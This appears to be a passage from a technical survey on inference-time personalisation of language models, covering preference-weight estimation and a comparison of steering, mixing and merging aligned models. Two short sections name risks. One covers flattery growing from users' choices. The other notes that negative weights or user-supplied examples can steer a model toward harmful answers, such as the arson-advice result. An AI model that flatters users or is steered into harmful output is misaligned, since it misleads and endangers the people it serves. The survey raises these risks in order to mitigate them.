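where dividing by the length of $\bar d$ makes the squared weights sum to 1. Individual weights can be negative. For a user who used language models only to learn languages, the average difference was 1.46 for "concise" and −1.19 for "old-fashioned". Adding a new choice only means updating the averages.

Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the Bradley–Terry model, but the derivation is exact only for a single pair. With several pairs, Bradley–Terry gives less credit for widening a gap that is already large, while Drift's rule gives the same credit at any size. The rule can also give a negative weight to an attribute the user likes but accepted less of in exchange for another. In the worked example, helpfulness would get a weight of −0.45 even if the user wanted it. Many varied pairs correct this if the attributes are uncorrelated and have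 equal spreads. But if concise answers also tend to be technical, for example, a user who wants only brevity will get a positive weight on "technical" as well.

These simplifications may be worth making when data are scarce. For one real user in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, Drift predicted 70% of held-out choices after 50 examples, better than an ordinary reward model trained on 500. Kim and colleagues also found it more stable than logistic regression. But their regression labelled each response as good or bad separately instead of fitting the difference between the two responses, so the comparison doesn't show how Drift's rule would do against the choice model above.

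The generation experiments used 100 choices from each of several synthetic personas. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the scores for steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024. GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones in 63% of comparisons, compared with 54% for choosing the best of ten responses and 52% for DPO training on the same choices.

Hypothesis Reweighting learns its objectives from ordinary preference data instead of naming them in advance. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attach 100 small output layers, called heads, to one reward model. Each head includes a fixed random network of its own, so after training on the same data the heads still disagree about cases that the data leave open. A few labelled pairs then decide how much each head counts:

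$$w_k \propto e^{-(\text{number of mistakes by head } k)}.$$

A head that gets all five pairs right counts 7.4 times as much as one that gets three right. This weighting has the same form as the Bayesian update, except that every mistake carries the same penalty, however confident the head was. With a loss that depends on confidence, a single mislabelled pair can reduce a good head's weight to almost zero. On one test of refusing dangerous requests, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy after ten labels, compared with 62.3% for the confidence-based loss.

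The extra heads add less than 1% to the computation. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the accuracy was:

| Labels per dataset | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 0 (all heads equal) | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 89.7% | 95.0% |

Lee and colleagues say one to five labels are enough to beat the best reward models of these sizes. One label made the smaller model less accurate than the original, and five labels brought it back to about the same accuracy. The method only ranks finished responses. When it chose among summaries, its win rate was 61.4% with equally weighted heads and 63.5% after 16 labels. Steering generation token by token would require heads that can score unfinished text.

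### Starting from a stated preference

A user may prefer to describe what they want. PAD, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, turns a written preference into weights on features that a reward model has learned. At each step it takes the ten likeliest tokens and picks the one that maximises

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, w_p \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features for token $a$ and $w_p$ the weights for preference $p$. Training has two stages. The reward model learns the features with $w_p$ held fixed, and then an added layer learns to predict $w_p$ from the description while the features stay fixed. Because that layer has 4,096 outputs, a handful of choices could not replace the description without strong assumptions about which weights are likely.

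PAD steered Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, toward helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, one at a time. GPT-4 judged the steered answers better than the unsteered model's in 84% of comparisons, against 78% when the preference was put in the prompt instead. PAD also did better than prompting on preferences absent from its training, such as "expert" and "creative". Asking for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together was harder. On one set of prompts, PAD won 88% of comparisons on humour but only 43% on helpfulness. Generation with PAD took two to three times as long as without steering.

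MATO, which Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, published in May 2026, needs no reward model. Users describe their objectives and give each one a starting weight. MATO scores tokens by contrasting prompts, much as Drift does, and changes the weights as it writes:

$$w_k = \frac{w_k^{\text{start}}\, e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{\text{start}}\, e^{-R_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the total score for objective $k$ in the text so far, and $\tau$ sets how close the weights stay to the user's. Objectives with lower scores than the others gain weight, which is a milder version of giving all the weight to the lowest-scoring objective. Before sampling each token, MATO combines the scores and then runs 80 small updates that strengthen the result.

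The correction can override the user's preference. At $\tau = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a lead of 2.2 in the total score cancels a nine-to-one preference. A user who gives one objective most of the weight should expect it to be ahead, but MATO reduces its weight because of that lead. Comparing each total with the share the user asked for would avoid this.

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four preferences assigned at random, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers met each preference on a scale from 1 to 5:

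| Qwen3-8B | Average rating | Lowest of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 3.66 | 2.34 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 |

Most of the gain came from telling the model the preferences. MATO's advantage was clearer when Luo and colleagues shifted weight between helpfulness and humour, where it produced a better Pareto front than putting the weights in the prompt. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained by reinforcement learning.

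### Learning from what a user has written

Some users have made no choices but have left a long record of their own text. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) describes a factorised ranking model that uses this record to rank finished responses. As a language model reads the request and the user's history and then writes a response, it computes an internal summary of each of the three. The ranker, a small network, takes these summaries and predicts how closely the response matches what the user would have written. Because it reuses computation the language model has already done, it scores responses thousands of times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

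The experiments covered nine datasets, including news headlines, answers to personal questions and explanations of recommendations. When general reward models chose among 64 responses, they achieved at most 23% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. The small ranker did better on every dataset. A reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better still, and the largest ranker, with 30 million parameters, achieved 45% to 94% of that model's gain.

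The ranker can also steer token choice when the language model is unsure what to write next. This worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four responses for headlines, similar short texts and answers to questions, and the best of one or two for recommendations. It did worse than ordinary sampling on the news dataset.

Ma and colleagues measure success by word overlap with the user's own text. That suits a tool that writes in the user's voice, but people often want to read something different from what they would write. Someone who writes long, informal messages may want short, formal answers.

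The table shows what each method needs from the user, how it changes the output and who stood in for the user in the tests.

| Method | What the user provides | Effect on the output | Test users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | Choices for each prompt | Ranks finished responses | 960 people and simulated users |
| T-POP | Choices over many prompts | Steers tokens | GPT-4o |
| Drift | 50 to 100 past choices | Steers tokens | Synthetic personas and six real users |
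| Hypothesis Reweighting | A few labelled pairs | Ranks finished responses | Existing preference datasets |
| PAD | A written preference | Steers tokens | Simulated users |
| MATO | Written objectives with weights | Steers tokens | Preferences assigned at random |
| Expert and adversarial prompts | Weights | Steers tokens | None; reward models graded the answers |
| Factorised ranking | Past text or a profile | Ranks finished responses, with optional steering | Existing text by real users |

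### Where the choice model can fail

*A user may care about something not on the list of objectives.* If the only objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, a user who likes short answers and keeps choosing brief refusals will seem to care about harmlessness. More such choices will only strengthen that mistaken inference. In Drift's tests, five attributes with carefully trained scorers (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) predicted people's choices less accurately than five prompted attributes selected from the longer list. Shortening the list also hurt accuracy slightly more for real users than for synthetic ones.

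Hypothesis Reweighting has the same limit, because it can only mix the heads it has. With examples of harmless answers, its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned for harmlessness reached 73.3%. A builder can detect a missing objective by holding back some of a user's choices and asking a few questions twice. If the user answers the repeated questions the same way 90% of the time but the fitted weights predict only 65% of the held-back choices, an objective is probably missing. The builder can then add attributes by prompting, or learn a free-form reward as T-POP does.

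*Weights may change with the request.* The same person may want jokes in a wedding toast and none in a medical answer. Lee and colleagues' experiments with mixed examples show how much this can matter. They fitted the heads to examples of correct mathematics, to examples of answering safe requests that sound dangerous, or to both:

| Examples used for fitting | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on safe requests |
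|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 99.7% | 84.2% |
| Half of each | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| Safe requests only | 72.6% | 88.3% |

These are two kinds of task rather than one person's tastes, but they show that weights learned on one kind of request can fail badly on another, and that a mixed set of examples prevents most of the damage. A builder can therefore collect choices across several kinds of request, start each kind from the user's overall weights, and adjust each kind's weights separately as the user makes more choices. In *Self-Guided Alignment*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the preferences behind each prompt, so that users set nothing. They report that it often beats methods with manual settings, though no model can tell from the prompt alone how two people who type the same words differ.

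*Choices alone can't separate strong preferences from careful choosing.* With a consistency factor $\kappa$ added to the model, the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ becomes $\sigma(\kappa\, w\cdot(r(a)-r(b)))$. In the worked example, a user with equal weights and $\kappa = 4$ makes the observed choice 88% of the time, and so does a user who cares only about harmlessness and has $\kappa = 1$. Answers to varied questions can distinguish these two users, because they reveal the proportions of the weights. But they don't show how much of $\kappa$ comes from strong preferences and how much from careful choosing.

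The program's inferences depend on the value it assumes for $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 4$, the posterior after the single choice would be 0.01, 0.46 and 0.53, which practically rules out the user who wants only helpfulness. UserAlign goes further and assumes that users make no errors. At $\kappa = 1$, a user whose true helpfulness weight is 0.8 would make that choice 40% of the time, and UserAlign would then rule out the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption for short sessions in which people have clear and stable preferences, and their human results support it there. The assumption is riskier if the program stores the weights for later use.

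Drift has a related problem with users who click at random. Their average differences are close to zero, but the rule scales them up to the standard length, so the decoder steers as hard as it would for a user with consistent tastes. The builder should shrink the weights towards a neutral default when the choices are few or conflicting. The builder should also set the guidance strength using a separate test of text quality, because the choices don't show how far the output can move from the base policy before its quality drops.

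*Simulated users may be too easy to model.* A language model playing "someone who likes concise answers" applies one simple rule every time. In the UserAlign study, participants were less satisfied when they followed their own tastes than when they played a persona. The difference was 7.6 percentage points after 20 questions about images and 3.4 after ten questions about food, though neither is conclusive given the standard errors. The study probably understates the gap between simulated and real users, because its personas were played by people, not language models.

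In Drift, Kim and colleagues predicted the choices of six real users, but those users never saw the steered answers, so the only evidence on generation for them is hand-picked examples. Kim and colleagues call for tests in which the same people return to judge new answers. We would learn more about personalisation from a small study of this kind, in which perhaps 50 people compare answers steered by their own weights with answers steered by a stranger's, than from another thousand simulated users. If people compared steered answers only with unsteered ones, a method could score well by improving everyone's answers in the same way.

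### Flattery and privacy

People often like answers that agree with them. If a user keeps choosing flattering answers, an accurate estimate of their weights will lead to more flattery. The effect can also reinforce itself, because once both answers in every pair are flattering, the user's choices no longer show whether they would give up some flattery for accuracy.

A decoder with named objectives can only increase qualities the builder has included, so the builder can leave agreement off the list and set a minimum for accuracy that no user choice can lower. This favors a short list of objectives, but flattery can still enter through an acceptable quality such as "uplifting", one of T-POP's test attributes. A reward network trained freely on the user's choices has no such list. The program should therefore keep asking some questions that make users choose between agreement and accuracy. It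 should also show users their weights in plain words, because someone who reads "you prefer answers that agree with you" may well decide to change that weight.

Lee and colleagues warn of a related risk, that users could deliberately supply examples that steer the model towards harmful answers. They suggest filtering the examples, restricting the kinds of feedback users can give, and keeping logs for audits. Kim and colleagues point out that naming the attributes lets an operator block harmful attributes before they reach the decoder. They also recommend an independent safety check on the finished answer.

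Storing a user's weights raises a privacy concern, because a profile on 40 attributes could suggest the person's education, mood or politics. A record of their choices could show even more. Bayesian updating needs to store only the current posterior, and Drift only its running averages and a count, so with either method the program can delete each choice after using it and keep the weights on the user's own device. But T-POP retrains on the full record of choices, and factorised ranking puts some of the user's past text or a written profile into every prompt.

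Deleting users' choices conflicts with keeping the audit logs that Lee and colleagues recommend, because nobody can check deleted examples for harm. A builder could keep the logs for a short, stated period and then delete them. The weights would remain, and they can be sensitive even without the choices. Users should be able to see and reset their weights and turn the estimation off.

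## Choosing between steering one model, mixing several and merging weights

A builder who can train the language model itself can apply a user's preference weights to versions of that model instead of to small scorers. The builder trains one version for each objective and then combines them. Policy mixing runs all the versions and combines their next-token probabilities, while weight merging averages their parameters into a single model before generation starts.

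### Mixing aligned models

Shi and colleagues call their form of policy mixing multi-objective decoding (MOD). The builder trains models $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$, one for each objective, with DPO or reinforcement learning. At every step each model reads the text so far, and the program picks the token $a$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}.$$

This is the same as adding the models' log-probabilities in the user's proportions, so the models must share a tokenizer. The formula omits the base policy because every aligned model already contains it, and it counts exactly once when the weights sum to 1. Any one model can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If the helpfulness model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the harmlessness model gives it 0.0001, the token's score at equal weights is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.009$.

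Taking the product token by token introduces the same error as adding soft values. Shi and colleagues derive other formulas, such as a weighted harmonic mean, for models trained with a penalty other than KL divergence.

In their main test, they trained three versions of Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, with reinforcement learning and compared mixing with merging. At equal weights the rewards were:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
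|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models mixed | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Three models merged | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Humour model alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

Shi and colleagues report that mixing improved on merging by 12.8%. Over all ten mixed settings the improvement averages 7.5%, and merging did better at three of them, including the two with the most weight on helpfulness. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a user who wanted all three qualities equally would have got a higher average reward from the humour model alone.

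That is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the best balance between reward and KL divergence. The three models' changes partly cancel when combined, so the mixture probably stays closer to the base policy than the humour model does. Shi and colleagues did not measure the divergence, because their decoder always picks the top token.

A builder can strengthen a mixture by multiplying every exponent by some $\gamma$ above 1 and giving the base policy the exponent $1-\gamma$, as Hamidieh and colleagues do, but then the base policy has to run as well. Strengthening a steered model takes no extra pass, because $1/\beta$ is already a setting in the decoder.

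Mixing also works with models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two general 13-billion-parameter models, all from the Tulu 2 family of 2023:

| Weight on the coding model | Coding | School arithmetic | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.57 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.0 |

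With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture beat that model on all three measures. At nearly equal weights, it was worse at coding than any of the three models alone (the general models scored 26.2 and 27.4). So a mixture can combine skills, but the builder has to find the weights by testing.

### Merging their parameters

If $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of the model trained for objective $i$, the merged model has the parameters

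$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon et al., 2023) introduced merging weights as a way to balance rewards. A merged model is the same size as one of the originals and runs at the same speed. It isn't obvious why merging should work, since a language model's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues assume *linear mode connectivity*, which means that on every reward, the merged model does at least as well as the weighted average of the original models' rewards. For example, if the helpfulness model earns 4 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and the harmlessness model earns 1 and 4, their equal merge should earn at least 2.5 on both.

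This assumption is plausible only if the models start from the same pretrained parameters and stay close to them. It fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues prove that it holds approximately when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and all the rewards curve along the same directions.

They tested merging by training LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning on pairs of rewards, including two for summaries. They measured each front by the area between the results and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries, merging scored 0.367 and retraining for every weighting scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging therefore came close to retraining while needing only two training runs.

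Mixing and merging are identical if the models differ only in their last layer, since that layer is linear and averaging its parameters averages the logits. When earlier layers differ, merging only approximates mixing, and the approximation worsens as the models' weights diverge. For example, attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so reversing the signs of both doesn't change the model's output. When Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of one of two small models, the mixture was unaffected, but the merged model got noticeably worse, because averaging a number with its negative gives zero.

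Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs like this. Shi and colleagues also prove that merging weights can't always produce the best combined policy, even with the usual KL penalty. Their proof constructs one such case but doesn't show how common they are. A builder can check a particular set of models by merging them in equal proportions and comparing the merged model's score on each reward with the average score of the originals.

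The preference weights may not be the best merging coefficients. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the weights directly or trying several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keeping the best.

### Memory and computation

For example, a base policy might have 70 billion parameters, and each of three objectives might have a scorer with 7 billion. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, steering needs $2 \times (70 + 3 \times 7) = 182$ GB for the parameters, mixing needs $2 \times 3 \times 70 = 420$ GB, and a merged model needs 140 GB. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters that run, so it follows the same ratios.

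These figures assume that every model is a full copy. If the aligned models or scorers are low-rank adapters, they can share one frozen model in memory, and each adapter usually adds less than 1 GB:

| | Full copies | Shared adapters | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with three ARMs | 182 GB | 154 GB | 1.3 |
| Steering with one joint ARM | 154 GB | 154 GB | 1.1 |
| Mixing three models | 420 GB | 140 GB | 3 |
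| One merged model | 140 GB | 140 GB | 1 |

In the last column, the unsteered model counts as 1. With adapters, mixing takes less memory than steering, but it still needs three passes through the large model because each adapter changes the calculations in almost every layer. Chen and colleagues report that each method they ran with a 7-billion-parameter model, including MOD, GenARM and PARM, took about 15 GB, which is roughly one copy of the model plus adapters.

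Compressing the base policy to 4 bits per parameter reduces it to 35 GB. Adding one shared 7-billion-parameter model for the scorers brings the total to 49 GB, which fits on a single 80 GB graphics card.

Each model also keeps a cache of its intermediate results for the text so far, which can reverse the comparison again. Llama 2 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token, but Llama 2 7B, which has an older attention design, stores 0.52 MB. For a conversation of 4,000 tokens, a merged 70B model needs 1.3 GB of cache, a mixture of three 70B models needs 3.9 GB, and a 70B model with three 7B scorers needs 7.6 GB. The same steering setup with Llama 3 70B and 8B models needs only 2.9 GB. On a server that handles many long conversations at once, the scorers' attention design may therefore matter more than their parameter count. Adapters don't reduce the cache, since each one produces different intermediate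 results.

The three methods differ more in training compute than in decoding compute. Mixing and merging both require training the large model once for each objective, even if only an adapter changes. Shi and colleagues needed three hours on two graphics cards to train each 7B model with DPO, and 18 hours on three cards to train each one with reinforcement learning. Steering trains only the scorers and leaves the 70B model unchanged.

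### How long users wait

Lin and colleagues timed three ways of steering a 7-billion-parameter model with 1.1-billion-parameter models and three objectives. All of them generated 512 tokens on one A40 graphics card. MOD's weak-to-strong variant uses the formula

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(a \mid s)}\,\prod_i \pi_{\text{small},i}(a \mid s)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi_{\text{small}}$ is the small model before alignment and $\pi_{\text{small},i}$ is the version trained for objective $i$.

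| | Small models in the formula | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MOD, weak-to-strong | 4 | 58.98 s |
| GenARM | 3 | 48.39 s |
| PARM | 1 | 38.96 s |

Removing two of GenARM's three scorers saved 9.4 seconds, so each scorer adds about 4.7 seconds and the base policy alone would take about 34 seconds. By this estimate, GenARM slows generation by 41% and PARM by 14%. Parameter counts are a good guide here, since they predict slowdowns of 47% and 16%. PARM's single pass needs a third of the scoring work, as Lin and colleagues claim, but it reduces total generation time by only a fifth.

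The saving is larger when the scorers are as big as the base policy. Chen and colleagues ran tests in which all the models had 7 billion parameters. PARM, which made two passes per token, took 14.3 seconds per prompt, and GenARM, which made three, took 22.3 seconds. Both work out to a little over 7 seconds per prompt for each pass made per token.

These programs appear to run the models one after another. With enough graphics cards, the models could run at the same time, and each token would take only as long as the slowest model plus the time to exchange results. A 7B scorer usually finishes well before a 70B base policy, so users would notice little extra delay. A mixture of three 70B models could be just as fast, but it would need three times the hardware of a single 70B model.

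Adapters can achieve the same speed with fewer resources. The program can put three copies of a conversation in one batch, each with its own adapter, and read the large model's parameters from memory only once per token. When few people are using the server, reading the parameters takes most of the time, so the extra copies add little. On a busy server, the processors have no spare capacity, so tripling the computation cuts the number of users it can serve to about a third.

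In speculative sampling, a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, which can reduce the number of passes through the large model. On Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues' method cut them from 128 to about 86 per answer. On two older models, generating answers with the method took about 40% longer than generating them without steering. Simply using an aligned draft model in standard speculative sampling doesn't work, because the standard version reproduces the large model's own distribution and so removes the steering. Aligning the draft model also makes the standard version reject more drafted tokens. With one pair of models, the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8%.

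### Serving users with different weights

With separate scorers or a mixture, the program uses the preference weights only when it adds up the scores. A server can therefore process many users in one batch with different weights for each. A user can also change the weights mid-conversation without invalidating any cache.

A merged model has the weights built into its parameters. Ten users with ten different settings would need ten merged 70B models, or 1,400 GB. Adapters again avoid the problem. If objective $i$ has the adapter $B_iA_i$, a merged layer computes

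$$\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i w_i B_i A_i\Big)h = \theta_0 h + \sum_i w_i\,B_i(A_i h),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input. The program can multiply the whole batch by $\theta_0$ once and then add each user's own combination of adapter outputs. This gives individual weights at almost the cost of one model. The program must average the products $B_iA_i$, because averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately gives a different model and brings back the sign problem.

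PARM can serve mixed batches in a similar way, since only a small matrix in each of its layers depends on the user. If the user changes the weights during a conversation, PARM only has to reprocess the text through the small scorer, whereas merging requires reprocessing it through the large model.

Servers should reject negative weights. When Shi and colleagues mixed a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with weights of 5 and −4, the average harmlessness reward was −14.88, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone. The mixture gave fluent advice on arson. The merged model produced only a repeated word at these settings, but that failure is not a dependable safeguard. A harmlessness scorer with a negative weight would probably have the same effect as the mixture, since the program would also subtract its scores.

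### Which method gives users what they ask for

The two direct comparisons between mixing several models and steering a single frozen model with scorers have conflicting results. Both tests balance helpfulness against harmlessness on Alpaca-7B. Their reward scales differ, so the numbers can be compared only within each test.

| | HV: Lin and colleagues | MIP: Lin and colleagues | HV: Chen and colleagues | MIP: Chen and colleagues |
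|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 102.64 | 0.502 |

In the test by Lin and colleagues, MOD had a lower HV than GenARM but a much higher MIP, so its results covered a smaller area but followed the weights better. PARM led on both measures. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the HV order is exactly reversed, and the MIPs are so close that they hardly distinguish the methods. The set-ups differ in several ways:

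| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MOD's adapters | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
| MOD's training constant $\beta_{\text{DPO}}$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| GenARM's adapters | Rank 8 | Rank 4 |
| Helpfulness weights | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Test prompts | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Longest answer | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |

Lin and colleagues trained MOD's models with the same settings as GenARM's, but the two methods use different losses, so a setting that suits one may not suit the other. Chen and colleagues used the settings from the original MOD work and gave MOD's adapters 16 times the rank of GenARM's. Either choice could change the ranking. Their main text also describes MOD as combining parameters, while their appendix gives a formula that adds logits. The appendix is probably right, because it matches the original method and the two passes per token that they report.

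The constant $\beta_{\text{DPO}}$ sets how far the aligned models can move from the base policy, and so how strongly a mixture steers. Each study tested MOD at only one strength. A different strength might have improved its HV, just as it might have improved GenARM's. Neither study reports KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the better results came from better steering or just stronger steering.

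Tests in which small models guide larger ones are also inconclusive. When Lin and colleagues used 7B models to guide Alpaca-65B, GenARM had a higher HV than MOD's weak-to-strong variant (114.76 against 96.57) but a lower MIP (1.81 against 2.94), the same pattern as on Alpaca-7B. With three objectives and 1.1B scorers, the two were almost equal, with an HV of 44.38 and a MIP of 0.93 for GenARM and 42.92 and 0.92 for MOD.

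The evidence doesn't show that mixing is generally better or worse than steering with separate ARMs. The 3% difference in HV between MOD and GenARM in Chen and colleagues' test could easily come from the choice of weights or a different training run.

There is more evidence that merging gives lower quality. It did worse than mixing in Lin and colleagues' test and in most of Shi and colleagues' tests, and it had a worse front than GenARM in Xu and colleagues' test. Rame and colleagues found merging nearly as good as retraining, so the loss may be small when the models stay close together. Lin and colleagues used a weak penalty ($\beta_{\text{DPO}} = 0.01$), which lets models move far apart and may have put merging at a disadvantage.

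A fairer comparison would use newer models, tune each method separately within the same training budget, try each at several strengths, and compare the rewards at equal KL divergence. All three approaches have existed since 2024, yet Lin et al. and Chen et al. ran their comparisons on models from 2023. Hamidieh et al. and Kurennoy et al. tested mixing on small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models but did not include a steered frozen model. Hu et al. did steer Qwen3, but not with several adjustable objectives.

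### Adding an objective or replacing the base model

Adding an objective requires one more small scorer with steering, but another version of the large model with mixing or merging. For merging, that version has to start from the same parameters as the others.

A new objective sometimes requires no further training. Hamidieh and colleagues approximate one by combining models trained for existing objectives. For each of a small set of prompts, they score several responses with the new reward and subtract the prompt's average score. They then use linear regression to predict these adjusted scores from how much more likely each aligned model makes the response than the base policy does, and take the coefficients as the mixing weights.

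The *coverage score*, which is the share of the variation in held-out scores that the regression explains, shows whether this is likely to work. The builder can try the mixture if the score is high, but needs to train a new model for the objective if it is low. Among 20 models trained on different rewards, the changes in response probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did, so existing models may cover more objectives than the ones they were trained for. A builder could run the same regression on the response rewards from several ARMs, though Hamidieh and colleagues did not test this.

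They also note that averaging adapters works less well as the number of models grows. Good results with two objectives may not carry over to more, so a builder with many objectives should test merging with all of them.

Steering has its clearest advantage when the base model is replaced. Small scorers can be reused, after retesting, if the new model has the same vocabulary. Aligned versions of the old model cannot usefully be merged with the new one, and mixing them in would keep the old model's knowledge and mistakes.

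*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) offers a partial solution for safety when the models have different vocabularies. It mixes the logits of a safety model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with those of a larger model. The five larger models include Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and models specialised for medicine, finance and mathematics. Only Qwen3-8B-Base shares the safety model's vocabulary. By default, ALIGNBEAM starts three candidate answers with different first tokens and mixes the two models' logits for the first six tokens of each. The larger model then finishes each answer alone, and ALIGNBEAM selects one.

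Mixing only the opening tokens keeps computation low and can be enough to turn an answer into a refusal. The mathematics model needed 20 mixed tokens, because with six it sometimes began to refuse and then complied anyway. This approach would work less well for humour or brevity, which depend on the whole answer.

### Hosted models and missing skills

Many companies offer their models only through an API. At every step, steering and mixing need the probabilities of at least the most likely next tokens, as in Han and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5. Sending a request over the internet for each token would also make generation very slow. Merging needs the model's parameters. If the API returns only text, the builder can still generate several complete answers and choose one with a weighted sum of rewards. The company running the model has full access, so it could offer any of the three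 methods.

A small scorer can't reliably promote good answers if it can't judge their quality. A 7-billion-parameter scorer may be able to judge whether an answer sounds polite but not whether a difficult proof is correct. It can still help with some reasoning, as in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests. Li and colleagues warn that a small model aligned for one task may do poorly on others. For a skill such as coding, full-size specialist models are a safer choice, and the Tulu mixture shows that they can add abilities a general model lacks.

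Lin and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also all measured timing with research code on a single graphics card. None of them describes a live service with long conversations and thousands of users whose weights differ. A merged model is the easiest to put into such a service because ordinary serving software can run it unchanged. Steering and mixing need software that keeps several models in step, token by token, and combines their logits. Before choosing either, a builder should measure waiting time and the number of users served at the expected load.

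| Situation | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The large model is too expensive to train | Separate small scorers | The large model stays frozen |
| Objectives or base models change often | Separate small scorers | A new objective needs one small model, and scorers may carry over |
| There are many settled objectives | One joint scorer | It adds only one small pass per token |
| The large model is trainable and speed matters most | Merged adapters | They cost little more than one model, even with different weights for each user |
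| Merged models do worse than the average of the originals | Mixing | It doesn't depend on averaging parameters |
| The objectives include skills that small models lack | Mixing full-size specialists | The specialists have the skills themselves |
| Everyone will use the same weights | Training one model on the weighted rewards | It has no extra cost during generation |
| An API returns only text | Choosing among complete answers | It needs neither logits nor parameters |
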